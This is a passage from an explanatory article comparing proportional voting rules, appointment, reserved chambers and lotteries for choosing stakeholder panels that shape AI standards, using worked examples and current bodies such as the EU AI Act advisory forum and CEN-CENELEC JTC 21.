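On a 20-seat panel with 1,000 voters, a quota is 50 voters, or 5%. A group of 200 has a proportional claim to four seats. If the panel is in the core, there is no set of four candidates that all 200 would prefer to it. Under sequential Phragmén, the theorem rules out only a set of two, because the group needs 100 voters per seat.

A group can still win its first seat with less than 10% of the vote, because the Droop version of PJR guarantees a panel member to any 48 voters who agree on a candidate. The new theorem adds little to Skowron's bound on average satisfaction for larger groups that agree on enough candidates. Under that bound, the 200 voters would already approve at least 1.5 panel members each on average, so some voter must approve two or more. The theorem matters more for groups whose voters approve different candidates.

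Sequential Phragmén's approximation factor is still impressive for such an old and simple rule. The best previous factor was 3.651, from the 2025 paper on approximately stable committees, which used a much more complicated method. The harmonic entropy rule's guarantee holds without any such factor, so sequential Phragmén's advantages over it must be something other than the strength of its guarantee.

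### What still favours sequential Phragmén

Sequential Phragmén never removes a member when the panel grows, while the three rules with stronger guarantees all can. In the earlier example with ten voters, proportional approval voting and the harmonic entropy rule both elect $c$ when there is one seat but replace $c$ with $a$ and $b$ when there are two. The Method of Equal Shares can change earlier choices because every voter's starting budget depends on the number of seats.

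It is unclear whether a rule can satisfy both EJR and committee monotonicity. Kehne and colleagues described this as a major open problem in 2025, and nobody appears to have solved it since. The two are compatible if voters approve parties that can each fill any number of seats. For individual candidates, Papasotiropoulos studies a committee-monotonic method that starts with everyone elected and repeatedly removes the candidate whose loss lowers the proportional approval score least. It satisfies EJR if at most two candidates lose, but it can fail once three do, as in an election with eight candidates for five seats.

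Thiele also suggested building the panel one member at a time, each time adding the candidate who raises the score most. This version, called sequential proportional approval voting, is committee monotonic and easy to count. Skowron found that it guarantees cohesive groups a higher average satisfaction than sequential Phragmén does. For a group with six quotas, Papasotiropoulos's approximation for panels of up to 200 gives an average of about 3.2 approved members per voter, compared with 2.5 under sequential Phragmén and five under the full rule. But the sequential version can fail even JR. In the election with B, it also gives the developers and deployers four seats.

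Committee monotonicity matters less if the organisers fix the number of seats before the vote than if they expect to add members later or fill seats at different times using new ballots. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) studies a related problem, in which voters make a series of decisions. Sequential Phragmén can make each decision as it arises, using only the loads from earlier rounds. The Method of Equal Shares requires the number of decisions in advance, and proportional approval voting requires all the ballots before the first decision.

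The other advantage of sequential Phragmén is that people can follow the count. Organisers could publish five short rows of scores for the invented election, and a patient group could reproduce them with a calculator. The Method of Equal Shares is only slightly harder to follow, but organisers would need to explain why it leaves seats empty. Since the two rules selected the same candidates for an average of 295 of 300 Polkadot seats, an organiser with a fixed panel size could reasonably choose either. The harmonic entropy rule would be much harder to follow, though its payments are easy to check.

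### Explaining a result to voters

A losing group will probably care more about why its candidate lost than about the name of a guarantee. Boehmer and colleagues (April 2026) designed their budget accounts to show how well each voter is represented, which members each voter helped to elect, whose support mattered for each member, and why a particular candidate lost.

In the election with B, an organiser could tell the patient advocates that they had the same budget as everyone else, 0.062 each. After spending 0.022 each on B, the 20 of them were together 0.20 of a unit short of electing P1. This explanation would show that their ballots did not count for less, though it wouldn't make B an adequate representative.

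The accounts can also show that a panel is unfair. If D1 to D5 fill every seat, then under any choice of payments the developers and deployers paid an average of 5/55 = 0.091 each, while the workers' representatives had budgets averaging at most 0.040, because otherwise they could have bought W1.

Several sets of accounts can fit the same panel, so choosing an explanation is partly a matter of judgement. Boehmer and colleagues propose Continuous Phragmén, in which voters gradually receive money and spend it on members they approve, as long as no losing candidate becomes affordable. It meets all but one of their requirements, and they prove that the remaining one conflicts with three of the others. A simpler method splits each member's cost equally among all supporters, but its accounts do not fully reflect voters' influence. In Boehmer and colleagues' experiments, panels that did badly on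 EJR+ also left some voters with low budgets under Continuous Phragmén. The experiments did not test whether voters found the explanations convincing.

| Rule | Guarantee | Committee monotonic | Computation | Ease of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential Phragmén | PJR+ (Droop), priceable, within a factor of two of the core | Yes | Fast, by hand in simple cases | Easy: equal budgets, one seat at a time |
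| Sequential proportional approval voting | Can fail JR | Yes | Fast, by hand in simple cases | Easy: one score per candidate and seat |
| Method of Equal Shares | EJR+, priceable | No | Fast, but may leave seats to fill | Fairly easy: equal budgets and an extra step |
| Proportional approval voting | EJR+ (Droop), core for up to seven seats | No | NP-hard, but easy for small panels | Moderate: one score per panel |
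| Harmonic entropy rule | Core | No | NP-hard for the best panel, polynomial for a panel in the core | Hard to follow, but payments are easy to check |

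## Reserved seats, appointment and lotteries

A government, an international organisation or a national standards body usually appoints the members of the main bodies that write or advise on AI rules, with some instruction to keep a balance. None of these main bodies uses any of these voting rules to choose its members. Appointment, reserved seats and lotteries are therefore the realistic alternatives to sequential Phragmén, and they can protect some groups that it would leave out.

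### How current bodies fill their seats

The EU AI Act set up an advisory forum of stakeholders. The European Commission must consult it when preparing requests for AI standards, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026). The Commission also appoints the forum's members. The legal text on its *Article 67* page requires the Commission to balance commercial and non-commercial interests, and small and large companies, but sets no numbers. Five bodies have permanent seats, three of them standards organisations. The Commission chose the other 174 members from more than 700 applications, according to its *AI Advisory Forum* page.

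Thirty-six of the 174 members, or 21%, represent registered non-profits, according to ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026). ECNL, a civil society group with a member on the forum, concludes that only a fifth of the seats go to groups that work for rights and the public interest. This measure is rough, because trade associations can also be non-profits, and ECNL does not break down the other 138 members, who include academics as well as companies. ECNL also criticises the Commission for taking nine months to choose members after applications closed. The forum therefore missed the first half of 2026, when officials were working on guidelines for high-risk systems.

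The standards come from JTC 21, the AI committee of CEN and CENELEC. Once the Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the matching parts of the AI Act. The national members of CEN and CENELEC appoint one delegation per country, and only those members can vote. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the committee's November 2025 meeting, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

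Nobody has published a reliable figure for industry's share of the committee. *Bias baked in* (2025), by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, used online profiles to identify 143 people who said they were involved. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, or 55% in total. Another 16% came from academia and think tanks, and 9% from civil society. The European Commission told the group that industry was still in the majority. But in February 2026 the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts, according to a March 2025 questionnaire.

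Both counts could be accurate for the people they cover. The first includes only people who advertise their role, and the second only people who answered. Some consultants may also have called themselves independent. The committee's membership list cannot resolve the difference, because it gives the national body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer. The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the inquiry in November without finding maladministration by the Commission, though she stressed the need for transparency.

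National delegations balance countries, but not necessarily interests. A company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries all made similar points at a meeting and turned out to have the same line manager.

EU law also recognises four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers in standards work. The EU helps fund them, giving an average of €1.37 million a year to the consumer body and €366,000 to the trade unions for work on all subjects. Some have real influence on AI standards. For example, the small-business body chairs the working group on risk management. But none of the four can vote on the committee, so their position is weaker than a reserved seat.

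The UN's scientific panel on AI assesses evidence rather than setting standards. The Secretary-General proposed its 40 members, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, they were chosen from over 2,600 applicants for their expertise and for balance between regions, sexes, and developed and developing countries. The panel has 19 women and 21 men, and no more than two members of any nationality. Some members come from the private sector, but the UN doesn't say how many. The panel's limits on membership would not prevent an industry majority.

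American standards bodies limit the share of places each interest can hold. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits private organisations that write standards, including the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group that published a standard on trustworthy AI in healthcare in 2021. ANSI's *Essential Requirements* make these organisations consider at least three categories of interest: producers, users and general interest. The traditional test is that no category should hold more than a third of the places for a safety standard, or a majority for any other standard. An organisation that fails the test has to seek more members from the underrepresented categories.

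A five-seat panel with three categories could not meet the safety test, because at least one category would have two members, which is already 40% of the panel. A six-seat panel could meet it only with exactly two members from each category. The majority test is easier to meet. It would limit the invented panel to two D candidates and produce D1, D2, W1, W2 and P1, the same result as the cap on members with conflicts of interest.

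### Separate chambers

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) shows how much someone has to decide in advance when groups get fixed shares of the vote. Its three chambers have equal votes, however many members each has, and each chamber splits its vote equally between members from the global North and South. At first the FSC gave economic interests only a quarter of the vote, and it moved to equal thirds a few years later. No voting rule could have derived these shares from ballots, so the members had to negotiate them.

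Suppose the organisers of the invented election expand the panel to six seats and give each group a chamber with two of them. If the patient advocates split evenly between P1 and P2, both candidates win. The same split left them without a seat in the single election for five seats.

Chambers also limit the damage from fake registrations. When every developer and deployer registered twice in the single election, the patient advocates lost P1, whereas extra industry ballots in a separate chamber could affect only the two industry seats. However, the rules on who may join the patients' chamber then matter much more. If a vendor set up local patient groups and registered them there, 11 newcomers who agreed on a candidate would be sure of one of the two patient seats. They would need 17 to be sure of a seat in a single election for six seats.

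Equal thirds would give the developers and deployers a third of the seats, although they have 55% of the ballots and PJR would entitle them to half. But that 55% resulted from how the organisers drew up the voter roll, which weakens the objection that they would be under-represented. If the organisers cannot defend that figure, equal thirds may be no more arbitrary, and at least everyone can see the choice.

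People who fit none of the categories do worse. For example, contractors who label training data might have to join a workers' chamber where hospital unions have most of the votes, or no chamber might accept them at all.

### Drawing members by lot

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, chosen partly at random, who hear evidence on an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. Organisers usually invite a large random sample, then draw members from those who volunteer so that the assembly matches the population on features such as age, region and education.

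These quotas prevent everyone from having the same chance of being selected. Suppose 200 people volunteer for 20 places, and half the places must go to people without a degree. If only 20 volunteers have no degree, each of them has a 50% chance, while each of the other 180 has a chance of about 6%. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) uses a method called leximin to keep such differences small. Leximin makes the lowest chance any volunteer has as high as the quotas allow, then the second lowest, and so on. It evens out chances only among volunteers, so people who could not spare the time to volunteer still have no chance.

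Quotas on single features can also miss combinations, such as older people in rural areas with a chronic illness. Six features with three values each give 729 combinations, far more than an assembly has seats.

The makeup of a small panel drawn by lot depends heavily on chance. The table compares sequential Phragmén with a random draw of five names from the 100 voters, without quotas. The last row is based on the assumption that five of the 20 patient advocates have rare diseases.

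| Group | Sequential Phragmén | Chance of at least one member by lot |
|---|---|---|
| 55 developers and deployers | Three members | 98% |
| 25 workers' representatives | One member | 77% |
| 20 patient advocates | One member | 68% |
| 5 patients with rare diseases | None without allies | 23% |

The lottery gives the smallest group a chance it would otherwise lack, but it leaves the patient advocates without a seat almost a third of the time and gives the developers and deployers a majority about 60% of the time. Quotas of three, one and one would remove the risk, but they amount to reserving seats. Chance matters much less with 100 members than with five, which is one reason assemblies are large.

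The UK tried a similar process in 2019, when two citizens' juries of 18 people each spent five days comparing AI systems, some more accurate and others better at explaining their decisions. Van der Veer and colleagues (2021) report the results in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*. For diagnosing strokes and matching kidney transplants, the jurors favoured accuracy. For recruitment and criminal justice, they valued explanations at least as much. The UK's data protection regulator, which had helped set up the juries, drew on them for the guidance on explaining AI decisions that it published with the Alan Turing Institute in 2020. The guidance advises organisations to consider the setting, but it is not legally binding, and the regulator decided its contents.

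Van der Veer and colleagues suggest that the public may care less about explanations in healthcare than professionals often assume. A panel chosen by lot might therefore disagree with P1 about what patients want. It isn't obvious which would be the better representative. The study's jurors were closer to typical members of the public, but a patient advocate may know about harms that most people have never encountered.

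### Small groups over several panels

Permanent assemblies that change their members regularly, like the one in the German-speaking community of Belgium since 2019, can also represent small groups over time. Kalaycı and Micha (2026), in *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens’ Assemblies*, give the example of a panel of four drawn from a population in which one group makes up half, another a quarter, and two more an eighth each. The largest group gets two seats, the second largest gets one, and the two smallest can take turns holding the last seat.

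To define representation without ballots, Kalaycı and Micha assume that organisers can measure how different any two people are, for instance by age, region and occupation. If a group contains $q$ quotas of people and any two of them differ by at most $r$, the panel should have at least $q$ members who are each within $\beta r$ of someone in the group. The strictest version sets $\beta$ to 1. The condition closely resembles PJR, with similarity in place of approval, and shares the weakness that these members may be close to only a few people in the group.

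Over time, the quota falls. After $t$ panels of sizes $k_1, \dots, k_t$, a group can claim its first seat once it has

$$\frac{n}{k_1 + \dots + k_t}$$

people. With 100 people and panels of five, that is 20 people for the first panel and five for the first four panels together, so the patients with rare diseases could claim one seat in 20.

It is difficult to guarantee that both the running total and every individual panel are representative. Kalaycı and Micha's method for doing so uses a weaker condition, which requires only one nearby member per quota-sized group, and its error factor grows roughly as $4^\ell$ for $\ell$ panels. With ten panels the factor is about a million, so the guarantee is almost meaningless. If only the running total has to be representative, they can keep the factor constant for any number of panels. In both cases everyone has an equal chance of serving. The results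 depend on how differences between people are measured, so somebody has to decide, for example, whether a rare disease counts for more than a postcode.

Sequential Phragmén could also spread representation over time if voters carried their loads from one election to the next. Suppose the same 100 people elect four panels of five, and the five patients with rare diseases approve only their own candidate. If loads reset at each election, every panel has three D members, one W member and one member for the other 15 advocates. If loads carry over, the panels are as follows:

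| Panel | Developers and deployers (55) | Workers (25) | Other patient advocates (15) | Rare diseases (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 11 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The totals match the groups' shares of the ballots exactly. But the patients with rare diseases wait until the fourth panel for a seat, and the other advocates have nobody on the second. That gap would be hard to accept if the second panel wrote the standard for sepsis alerts. Organisers would also have to record each voter's load, which is difficult with a secret ballot, and decide what load a new voter starts with.

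### Consent, expertise and capture

An election's advantage over the other methods is that people on the roll have approved of the panelists. P1 can claim to speak for 20 advocates because they chose P1, and they can choose somebody else next time. A person drawn by lot can claim only to have had a fair chance, and an appointee's authority comes from whoever made the appointment. That authority can be respectable, as with the General Assembly, but appointment is a poor choice when the appointing body has a stake in the standard. ONC removed model cards partly to reduce the burden on developers, so few physicians would trust it to pick a panel to review that decision.

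Appointment is probably best for expertise. The UN could compare over 2,600 applicants and look for a mixture of disciplines, which voters with approval ballots cannot coordinate to produce. Lotteries are weakest for expertise. The juries suggest that ordinary people can make sensible judgements about trade-offs once experts have explained the options, but they would struggle to draft a testing protocol in five days.

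Lotteries seem the hardest to capture at the selection stage, because no trade association can campaign to have its members drawn. It could still try to influence the briefing materials and the choice of expert witnesses, which matter more when panel members start out knowing little. Appointment depends on a single body resisting pressure. Under sequential Phragmén, an outside group needs enough voter support for every seat it takes, but a company with enough staff time can organise voters openly and within the rules.

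The best selection method for a small group depends on the kind of group. Sequential Phragmén works well for a united group with a quota of votes, even if officials have never heard of it. A scattered group that officials recognise, such as patients, is safer with a reserved seat. A group that is both tiny and unrecognised is unlikely to get a seat except through a lottery or over a series of panels.

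### Combining the methods

One hybrid runs sequential Phragmén separately within each chamber. Proportional justified representation (PJR) then holds inside every chamber but not for the electorate as a whole. Another hybrid holds a single election and weights the ballots so that each of the three groups has a third of the total weight. PJR then holds for shares of the weight, and voters can still approve candidates from any group. The table shows how many voters who agree on a candidate are enough to guarantee them one of six seats.

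| Method | Developers and deployers | Workers | Patient advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single election, equal ballots | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Two seats per chamber | 19 | 9 | 7 |
| Single election, equal weight per group | 24 | 11 | 9 |

The two smaller groups need the fewest votes to win a seat when each group has its own chamber, but chambers can shut out interests that cut across groups. Candidate X, for example, has 20 supporters who are concerned about disability: eight developers and deployers, seven workers' representatives and five patient advocates. If all 20 approve only X, X is sure to win a seat in a single election, weighted or unweighted, because they have 20% of the ballots and about 22.5% of the weight. If X has to stand in the workers' chamber, only seven of them can vote for X, and W1 and W2 win. The weighted election therefore looks like the better compromise. Organisers still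 have to sort the voters into groups and defend the weights, but they don't have to sort the candidates.

ANSI's limits are also compatible with the rule if each candidate belongs to only one category, because Masařík and colleagues' adapted version of sequential Phragmén then satisfies a weaker form of PJR. This weaker guarantee would not help a group whose own candidates are in a category that has already reached its limit.

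Organisers might instead elect four members and appoint the fifth, perhaps to represent a scattered group that won no seat. The first four winners in the invented election are D1, D2, W1 and P1. With four elected seats, a group needs 21 voters to be sure of one, so the 20 patient advocates would still elect P1 but would no longer be guaranteed a seat. The appointee could also become the most powerful person on the panel, with the deciding vote whenever the two D members disagree with W1 and P1. It would therefore be better to let the elected members agree on the fifth, or to draw the name by lot from a list they all accept.

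A randomly drawn assembly could also cast the approval ballots. Its members would have time to question the candidates, and organisers would not have to worry about duplicate registrations or unequal turnout. A trade association could not prepare its voters in advance, because nobody would know who they were. The panel would still consist of people who chose to stand and knew the subject. But if the organisers drew the assembly from the general public, very few members would build or deploy AI, so developers might win no seats unless other members approved them.

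PJR would hold for the assembly's ballots, but only with some probability for the population the assembly is drawn from. Suppose 20% of the population would approve P1 and organisers draw 100 people without quotas. There is about a 19% chance that fewer than 17 of them support P1, in which case its supporters are not guaranteed one of the five seats. With 1,000 people, the equivalent risk is below 1%. An assembly that size would be expensive to bring together for a week, though it could perhaps meet online to hear the candidates and vote.

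Choosing the panel from among the assembly's own members can leave a large group unrepresented, even when both selections are proportional. Suppose half the population belongs to group A and half to group B, and everyone within a group is identical. An assembly of three with one A and two Bs is as proportional as three seats allow. A panel of two Bs then counts as proportional for that assembly, because the single A is less than the quota of one and a half, so half the population has no one on the panel. Kalaycı and Micha prove that this failure can be arbitrarily bad when the assembly's size is not a multiple of the panel's. When it is a multiple, the error is bounded, but even if the assembly and the panel each meet the proportionality condition exactly at their own step, the combined process is guaranteed to meet it only within a factor of three.
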